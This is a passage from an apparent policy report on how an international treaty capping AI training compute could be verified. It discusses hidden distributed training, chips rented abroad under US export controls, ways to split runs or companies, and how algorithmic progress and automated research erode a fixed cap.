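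A long run also gives people more time to report it. If each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of being reported by a landlord, technician or supplier, two sites would have a 5% chance of at least one report over two years, 34 sites would have a 56% chance, and 625 sites would almost certainly produce several reports. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups, but not against states, whose staff are harder to reach. A single report can be enough to expose the network, because inspectors who enter one site may find evidence of the others. Inspectors should visit as many suspected sites as possible at once, since the newest methods keep a run going when some sites drop out.

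*The Closing Window* (2026) mentions asking internet providers to watch for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but says a competent adversary might defeat this monitoring. Rahman expects it to fail, because a site may need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American household, and the operator can vary the timing of the traffic and route it through other servers. Capping everyone's connection speed would hurt the whole population and still not stop a state.

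A better remedy is to change the registration rule. The draft treaty's threshold counts only speed, so an operator can stay under it by using slow chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are slightly below 16 H100-equivalents, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. This would reduce the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

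A 50% surcharge would hardly deter a state, so the benefit would come mainly from the extra sites, each of which needs premises, deliveries and repairs. The burden on honest owners would be small, because ordinary research workstations and eight-chip servers stay below the limit. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the size threshold if a memory limit is not enough, but this would subject many more small owners to inspection and make chip tracking more intrusive.

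So far nobody has published a distributed run of the size that worries Rahman. The largest run using these methods is Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the draft treaty's limit and less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5. Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026 and roughly matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023.

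A state or a large company could spend far more than these volunteers, and AI companies have a legitimate reason to improve the technique, since it lets them combine data centres when no single site can get enough electricity. But Rahman's efficiency factors come largely from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. The two-site run is close to what people have already done, but the 4,706-site run uses far more sites than anybody has tried, and Rahman's estimates for it are much less certain.

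## Foreign cloud access and countries outside the agreement

By renting a cluster, a company avoids nearly all the trouble of hiding its own, which involves buying the chips, finding a building and keeping its staff quiet. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour in 2024. At that price the run would cost about $1.4 million, whereas buying the 1,000 chips needed to finish it in a month would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million. When the run ends, the renter stops paying and the cloud company gives the machines to another customer.

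The rented chips usually sit in a large commercial data centre whose location is public, so the verifier's problem should be working out who is using them and for what. The best evidence on this comes from American controls on selling AI chips to China, because Chinese companies have spent years renting the chips they could not buy.

### Owning, hosting and using

One company may own a data center building, another the chips inside it, and a third may sell access to those chips. The customer who decides what the chips compute may be in another country. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, has noted that other companies may guard the building and the network.

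Leading AI developers own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that cloud companies owned virtually all of them. The same goes for Anthropic, which does much of its work on an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on the chips developers own would therefore hardly affect either company, and enforcing a cap on the chips they use would depend on records from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies.

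It can also be unclear whether a developer "uses" chips on which a cloud partner runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers on machines that OpenAI may not control and so could not switch to research. Epoch AI thinks these machines could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If a cloud partner ran the reference developer's models on 250,000 H100-equivalents in this way, and those chips counted as the developer's, the 5% that the compute rule allows for research would rise from 50,000 to 62,500 H100-equivalents, even though the developer could not run experiments on the partner's chips. The rule should apply the 5% only to chips that the developer can direct, whoever owns them.

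### Where 20,000 extra chips could come from

Suppose the reference developer wants to do capability research on 20,000 H100-equivalents beyond its 50,000, and rents them.

| Source of the chips | If the cap counts only chips the developer owns | If the cap counts all chips the developer uses | Where the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company in another member state | Uncovered | Unlawful, and concealed if the developer leaves it out of its declaration | The cloud company's declaration and customer list |
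| Cloud company in a non-member state | Uncovered | Unlawful if the developer's home law reaches abroad, otherwise uncovered | Payments, data traffic and staff at the developer |
| Foreign subsidiary that rents or buys | Uncovered | Unlawful only if the law treats parent and subsidiary as one | Company registers and group accounts |
| Reseller that rents in its own name | Uncovered | Unlawful and concealed | Bank records and the reseller's contracts |

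Renting chips in another member state is the easiest form of foreign cloud access to catch. The cloud company has declared the chips and knows its customer, so the verifier only has to compare the two countries' lists. But both governments have to hand over their lists, and a host country that earns money from the rental may delay.

BIS (2026) restated in May guidance that suppliers need an export licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. Looser ties, such as loans, can escape this test because a lender is not a parent company. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Singapore filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, a cloud provider under investigation.

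The compute rule only needs to count chips rented abroad, because the home government can then enforce the cap through the developer's own accounts. The capability and use rules are harder to extend across a border. A subsidiary's researchers in a non-member state could have the October model write training code on a few rented servers and send the code home as text. To stop them, the home government would have to forbid its companies to do such research anywhere, as the United States forbids its companies to bribe foreign officials. It would also have to forbid the parent company to use the results, which would be hard to enforce because code from abroad looks much like any other code.

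### Renting what they could not buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but the controls applied to physical chips crossing a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia H100 could therefore rent one, even one located in the United States. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* relays a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use in the United States. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third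 parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

Much of the business then grew up in South-East Asia. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data centre capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing about the risks of renting there. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them.

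AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 15,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in two days. At Anthropic's 2024 price, $3 billion would rent about 175,000 H100-equivalents for a year, but the actual number depends heavily on the length of the leases, and prices have surely changed since.

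There is much less evidence of what the customers did with the chips. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand to train its models and get around the export controls. People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies train their models abroad, where they can get the most powerful chips, and run the finished models in China. But the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes Moonshot asking European operators mainly about inference.

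Nearly all of this was lawful when it happened. Caijing lists three exceptions: renting by a company on an American blacklist without a licence, renting through a shell company that hides the real customer, and shipping the chips home. Most of these cases therefore show companies switching to a lawful alternative, which makes them a weaker guide to what would happen under a treaty. A customer that breaks no law has little reason to hide, so journalists could find ByteDance and Tencent with ordinary reporting. They would have a harder time finding a customer that faced prosecution.

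Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, is closer to the treaty case. American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, which it denies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce and the Singapore authorities jointly inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Prosecutors need stronger proof than a verifier does, but even the first year, from opening the investigation to inspecting the company, would be far too slow for enforcing a limit on research.

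### The November rule and the bill behind it

The government had only recently started to look at lawful rentals as a whole. In August 2026, almost four years after the first controls, the enforcement arm of BIS began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains a new rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule therefore restricts the rental of computing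 only by controlling chip sales.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a run at the draft treaty's limit in less than six weeks. The draft treaty allows only 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

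BIS closed several gaps in advance. Operators must count data centres that share work as a single system. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Suppliers also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

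Two weak points affect attribution. One is the word "know". American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a long enough chain of resellers can leave a chip supplier honestly ignorant. The other is that the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group. A company that rented 700 H100-equivalents from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,000 in all, and no operator would exceed the threshold. Distributed training methods could combine them, at some loss. The rule's drafters may have to decide whether data centres count as linked when only the customer connects them, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how capacity is added up.

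Congress is considering a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In mid-November it was still waiting for the Senate, where a version has both Republican and Democratic sponsors. Until it becomes law, the American position remains a compromise. Wiley's lawyers think the November rule narrows the old view that renting access to chips is not exporting them, but doesn't fully reverse it.

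Four days before BIS announced the rule, AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected restrictions. A treaty negotiated in public over several years would give cheaters much longer to lease capacity abroad.

### Who is using the chips, and for what

The New York Times analysis suggests that a determined outsider can often work out who is behind a data centre. Its reporters had investment filings, trade records and industry data, but no power to inspect sites. However, knowing that a data centre has a Chinese customer reveals little about how many chips that customer uses. If the reference developer secretly rented a tenth of a site's 200,000 H100-equivalents, every satellite image and most corporate filings would look the same as if it had rented none.

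Attribution also requires establishing what the user ran. A cloud company that rents out whole servers normally doesn't read what its customers run on them. It can measure power and network traffic, and a large training run has a recognisable pattern because its chips exchange data constantly. But research agents and models generating attempts for reinforcement learning both produce ordinary inference. The host's measurements are therefore nearly useless for checking a use restriction, and the verifier has to get code and records from the developer. For a compute cap, the host only has to report how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

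For large commercial sites, it is therefore fairly accurate to say that the data centre is visible but the user is not. However, users have been easier to identify than their purposes, at least while renting was legal.

### Checking customers, rentals and locations

Governments have begun to ask companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are, as banks must. The Federal Register text of a January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China requires the recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote users. Exporters must also give BIS a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A treaty could require every cloud company in a member state to verify a customer's legal identity, ultimate parent and source of payment. These checks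 would deal with careless cheats and subsidiaries. Shell companies with invented owners, like those MiniMax used to reach Claude, would still get through wherever company registers are poor.

Which rentals a reporting rule would catch depends on its threshold. A 10^24 run takes 700,000 chip-hours, as calculated earlier, but a 10^22 run, the size at which the draft treaty starts to require notice, takes only 7,000 and costs about $14,000. A threshold low enough to catch runs of that size would also catch a great many universities and start-ups. A threshold of 100,000 chip-hours a year, or about $200,000, would miss the small runs but still catch a run at the 10^24 limit, even if the customer split it among six companies.

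A cheater could use more than six, so member states would have to pool the reports by ultimate parent. The pooled register would show which companies were starting large projects and when, which would be valuable information to their rivals. Voluntary reporting avoids the register but achieves much less, because a provider earns money from the customer it would be reporting. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes a bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the US Commerce Department.

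Location checks are less useful against foreign cloud access than their prominence suggests. Senate bills would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to catch diversion, and signed replies from the chips could show roughly where they are. But Tencent's chips in Indonesia would pass such a check, because Indonesia is where they are supposed to be. The check guards against smuggling and identifies which host the verifier should ask for customer records, but it doesn't show who is using the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could distinguish inference from training. Until those exist, they would give inspectors continuing physical access, which is possible only where the host government has agreed to it.

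### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The researchers would therefore try to bring every country into the agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would pressure countries that refused, first with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then with sanctions and visa bans, and finally by other means of disrupting their AI work.

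Few non-members could build a frontier model with their own people, but many could host the chips on which a member state's company breaks the rules. Pressure on a host works mainly through its future chip purchases, and the November rule gives some early evidence of this. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners of a temporary halt to shipments after the rule came in. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, shortly before the rule, Nvidia had also begun to impose its own requirement that at least 51% of its partners' customers be non-Chinese. The quota limits only the Chinese share of customers, so a partner that doubled in size could double its Chinese business and still comply.

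Under American controls alone, a country that hosts data centres can still buy from Huawei if Huawei has chips to spare. If China joined the agreement, countries outside it would have almost nobody left to buy from, so the same conditions on chip supply would be much stronger. Those conditions would also apply to countries such as Malaysia, whose data centres serve mostly honest customers, and a government that loses its chip supply because of one tenant may decide that the agreement is directed against it.

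Supply conditions cannot recover chips that a host already has. The operator of Tencent's 15,000 H100-equivalents in Indonesia could refuse every new requirement, give up its next order and keep renting out the cluster until the hardware fails. For those chips, the verifier would have to rely on evidence from the developer's side of the rental, such as payments to a foreign company, engineers logging in to foreign machines and large file transfers in both directions.

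## Getting more research out of a capped amount of computing

A developer can evade a compute cap by using hidden chips or chips rented abroad, or by dividing the work on its declared chips so that no single figure exceeds the limit. Better counting rules can stop most of this, but a cap can still fail without any cheating, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. A cap fixed at the same number of operations therefore allows more capable models and more research every year.

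### Dividing runs, companies and months

Suppose the reference developer wants a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the draft treaty's limit for a single run. It could train for 9 × 10^23 FLOP, save the parameters, and continue from them in what it records as a new run. Twelve such runs would produce the model. It could also train several copies side by side and average their parameters, as distributed training does between sites, though this would waste some computation.

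A verifier can prevent this by counting operations per model instead of per run. The limit would then cover all the computing behind the final model, including the training of every earlier model it started from and every copy averaged into it. The draft treaty does something similar for models older than the agreement by setting a separate, lower limit on their further training. Inspectors can tell whether a supposedly new run started from a trained model, because a model with random parameters makes very large errors at first.

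Computing spent on generating training data is harder to count. A company could take operations that the cap forbids it to spend on training, use them to have one model write text, and then train another model on that text in a small run. If the rule counted the first model's entire training toward the second model's limit, hardly any new model would be legal, because the web now contains so much AI-written text. A workable rule would instead count the operations used to produce any text that the company generated or commissioned for training. Even then, the company could train a dozen models, each under the limit and good at one kind of research task, and have a small program send each request to the right one. Only a cap on total research computing would limit that.

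Splitting the company doesn't get around the compute rule if its 5% cap covers every part, but it can help if the rule exempts small companies. The Californian bill would cover only the five fastest-moving labs, and felipecalerof's tax on research computing would start above a threshold, to spare small developers. If the reference developer moved 100,000 of its H100-equivalents into a new company outside such a rule, that company could use all of them for research and license the results back. The parent could still use 5% of its remaining 900,000, so together they would have 145,000 for research instead of 50,000. felipecalerof concedes that caps on companies encourage such splits, and that somebody would have to add up the computing of related entities.

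If the cap counted only companies under common ownership together, a developer could evade it by having friendly investors own the new company. The rule should therefore also count the computing of any firm that gives the developer research results on terms nobody else can get. Licensing contracts would be evidence of such a tie, and so would a group of researchers who left the developer together.

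A cap set as a share of a company's computing also rewards mergers. If the reference developer bought a cloud company with a million H100-equivalents of customer work, its research allowance would double. A fixed number of research chips per company would remove that incentive but again reward splitting a company, because each new company would get its own allowance.

The compute rule sets an average over a month, so the company could also save its allowance and use it in 36 hours on all million chips. At 40% of peak speed, that would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, not far below the estimate for GPT-5. If it did this at the end of one month and again at the start of the next, a single run could reach 10^26 operations without breaking either month's average. The company might struggle to get a million chips in many buildings to work on one model, but it could do the same amount of computing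 with a third of them running for three times as long.

Averaging over any 30 consecutive days, instead of calendar months, would halve the largest possible run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) mentions another remedy, a budget of operations that renews only after an audit, and considers capping the hardware an actor may own and use. Under a hardware cap, an actor can't save up the unused speed of an idle chip but can run the chip for longer.

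Computing done before a cap takes effect doesn't count against it, so a month's notice would help a developer considerably. In that time the reference developer's fleet could perform about 10^27 operations, enough to train one last model at a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. It could also generate text for later training, or run thousands of experiments and keep the results.

Drafters could respond by dating the limit from its announcement and by counting the operations behind any older data or model toward the total for later models that build on it. To apply this, the verifier would need the developer to hand over, on the first day, a hash of every model and dataset it holds. Inspectors would then question any later run that read a file matching neither this inventory nor a job logged since. They would still miss the results of the early experiments, because those are short enough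 to write in a notebook.

### How fast a fixed cap wears out

The ability that a model gains from a training run depends on the number of operations and on how well the training method uses them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the two into one quantity:

effective computing = computing × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the amount of computing a developer needs to reach a given ability. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, efficiency has doubled.

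Suppose a cap fixes the computing in a run, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same run is worth g^t times as much as when the cap began. It matches a run k times larger, done with the old methods, when g^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

If efficiency triples every year, a capped developer needs ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to match a run 100 times larger. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it needs two years. Under the draft treaty, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would by then do the work of a 10^26 FLOP run that used the methods available when the treaty began.

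Published estimates of g differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first five estimates in this table, and the last comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| What the estimate covers | g per year | Years to match a run 100 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5 | 5.0 |
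| Pre-training, from a broad survey of models | 3 | 4.2 |
| All improvements to a model, lower estimate | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| All improvements to a model, higher estimate | 10 | 2.0 |
| Catching up with an ability that others have reached | 60 | 1.1 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three separate estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given result falls, and finds similar halving times of six to eight months. That corresponds to a g between 2.8 and 4.

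The MIRI figure is an outlier partly because it measures something different. For each level of ability, the analysis tracks the least training computing any model had used to reach it, and how that amount fell over time. Some of the record-setting models presumably learned from the answers of stronger ones, so the figure may leave out the computing used to train those stronger models. But a capped developer with uncapped rivals could also learn from stronger models, and so could catch up faster than the middle rows suggest.

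To keep the permitted ability constant, the verifier would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 3, the draft treaty's limit would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 in 4.2 years. A cluster too small for the draft to monitor can finish a run of that size in about a week. Regulators can therefore lower the cap for only a few years before it covers runs that inspectors cannot detect.

A cap set as a share of the company's fleet loses its effect faster, because the fleet grows too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the reference developer's fleet keeps pace and the computing needed per experiment falls threefold a year (g = 3), its effective research computing grows about tenfold a year. The August split would cut its research chips from 640,000 to 50,000, a factor of 12.8. The company would regain its old level of effective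 research computing after about 13 months, but an uncapped rival that had grown just as fast would still have 12.8 times as much.

felipecalerof calls the growing gap between what a cap allows and what is technically possible an "overhang". Better methods improve lawful and forbidden runs alike, but a growing fleet widens the gap. The reference developer could already do a month-long run a thousand times larger than the draft treaty allows. After three years of 3.3-fold growth in its chips, it could do one about 36,000 times larger. The reward for cheating therefore rises every year, while reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper and more actors can afford it. For this reason felipecalerof favours caps that rise slowly over caps that stay put. Over a long slowdown, weaker demand might also slow the improvement of chips, which would let the overhang grow more slowly.

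The formula also assumes that the capped developer benefits from every improvement in the field. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same assumption about developers with little computing, but acknowledges that companies may keep their best methods secret. Secrecy would slow catching up but not prevent it in the long run, as long as some improvements still spread.

### What researchers can find with small experiments

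A cap on research computing should also lower g, because researchers need computing to find better methods. In the study behind Scher's figure of eight H100-equivalents, Barnett tried to measure how much they need. The study lists 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those the developers kept from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the operations in all its training experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Some of the numbers came directly from the researchers who did the work.

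The most famous entry is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips that together ran at less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP to develop because they only make the same calculation run faster. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many processors, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

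Barnett then asked which of these discoveries a cap would have prevented. A limit on operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would the limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap looks even less effective for the reference developer, whose 50,000 research chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could repeat a set of experiments totalling 10^21 FLOP more than 50,000 times a month.

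In one respect, the comparison understates how much a cap would restrict research, because Barnett leaves out the failed experiments that preceded the successful ones reported in the papers, and most of the later tests at larger scale. The study also omits post-training and everything that closed companies have kept secret. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save computing power, and under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

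New methods are also taking more computing to develop. The number of operations used to develop one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend holds until 2028, the median method will take around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The reference developer would then have enough computing for only about 50 such discoveries a month, even if no attempts failed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found much stronger evidence that scale matters. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same result. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed less than tenfold. Adding published estimates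 for those they could not test brought the total to about 76-fold.

The missing gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of typical notable models in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. A 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on made no difference in small runs but gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 size. The Transformer and this correction together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

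The 2023 figure is extrapolated several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The study stops before the recent advances in reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale more or less than pre-training does. But Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing can prevent researchers from recognising a method whose advantage appears only in large runs, because it may look unremarkable in a small one.

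The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett measured how much computing it takes to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the method helps in use. The Transformer took little computing to find and was already much better than the LSTM at the scale used in 2017, but most of its present benefit came from later growth in computing. A developer who could never train large models might still have discovered it, but would have gained far less from it.

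That supports using the lower rows of g for a developer that the cap holds to small runs. At 1.5 times a year, it would need 11 years to match a run 100 times larger. But the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is not that small. It is about 77 times Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Every gain they describe would have been available under the draft, and the cap would rule out only new methods that start to help above it.

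Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, a firm limit on the size of training runs works better than people thought, and a ban on algorithmic research is less necessary. The AI 2040 scenario takes the opposite approach, letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while holding back better algorithms. Holding them back would get harder as runs grew, because good methods are easier to recognize at large scale. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

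### Whether experiments hold back automated researchers

AI systems that do research could produce far more ideas and code than people do, but testing those ideas still requires chips. If tests are the scarce input, a compute cap limits automated research almost as firmly as it limits human research, but the cap is much weaker if clever planning can replace tests.

Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which Y is the pace of progress, K is computing and L is thinking work, by people or AI. All three start at 1:

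Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the pace has a ceiling of K × 2^(−1/ρ), however much thinking is added. An estimate for American manufacturing puts ρ at about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly six times the starting pace. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the starting pace.

The ceiling is proportional to K, so a cap lowers it. The August split would leave the reference developer with about 8% of its former research computing. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise its pace to at most 2.5 times the level before the cap. At ρ = −0.4, they could not restore half of that earlier pace. The real pace would be lower still, since the inference that runs the AI researchers also counts toward the cap.

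Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that figures from manufacturing overstate how much limited compute would hold back AI research. The figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. An AI company can also shrink its experiments or stop them early, which a washing-machine factory has no equivalent way of doing. Davidson also points out that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so more of them can run on the same hardware.

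Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't make those more numerous. Davidson answers that progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer such experiments because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and at the upper end of that range the ceiling practically disappears. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training computing could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

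*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years, to examine how computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. In the paper's simpler model, computing and labour replace each other easily and research has no ceiling. The second model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, and in it extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

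The data are not enough to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. In the estimate that felipecalerof uses, final training runs take only about 10% of the total, which would make research computing about nine times as large as training computing. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

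If the second model is right, however, a cap on single runs could speed up research into better methods. A limit of 10^24 FLOP keeps the largest lawful run small enough that a company with a big fleet can run many full-size tests. At 40% of peak speed, the reference developer's 50,000 research chips could complete about 50 a month. Any slowing would have to come from the cap on total research computing, which would need to be low enough to make even tests of this size scarce.

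Newer work leaves the dispute open. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks. AI progress lets AI do more of the tasks and get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. With fixed computing, progress speeds up only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. Progress sped up in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. The model leaves out experiments, so a shortage of them would lower these figures.

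Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. By their rough calculation, it would be if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%, but the recent figure is about 9% and rising. They found no public data on how much companies spend on inference for research, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months.

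*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the opposite case. In its model, better algorithms come from spending on computing, and growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in computing. If computing stopped growing, AI ability would stop growing too, and a fixed cap would stay effective indefinitely. The model rules out a software-driven explosion by assumption, so it shows how a cap could hold but gives little reason to expect that it will.

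The waiting times in the table assume a constant g, so they would be far too long if automated research took off. At Davidson's 100,000-fold growth, a capped developer would match a run 100 times larger in less than five months. For this reason, Eth and Davidson (2025) warn in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated for the leading developers. They propose adding continuous monitoring of companies' research and tests of the strongest models that companies use internally.

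### Catching new methods in large training runs

A compute cap would erode more slowly if the research that erodes it were restricted. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict any research that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, along with research on training methods for scattered or consumer hardware. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor, and could redraw the categories as circumstances change. Article VIII would also forbid governments to help with banned research, including by teaching or publishing it.

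But Barnett's results mean that much of this research fits on a machine that no inspector will find. Inspectors would have to catch the resulting methods when somebody uses them, through Scher's review of large declared runs. Developers would submit the complete code for every training run on monitored chips, or for every run above a certain size. A reviewer, probably an AI system so that the code stays private, would compare the methods in the code with known ones and flag anything new unless it had no bearing on frontier AI.

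Gundlach and colleagues' findings strengthen the check, because a cheater most needs a large cluster for the methods whose value grows most with scale.

The compute rule limits research but doesn't ban it, so a new method is not in itself a violation. The reviewer would have to ask where the method came from. If the reference developer's latest run used a technique that appears nowhere in the logs of its 50,000 research chips, the developer either did the experiments on other chips or got the result from another company, and it would have to produce the records.

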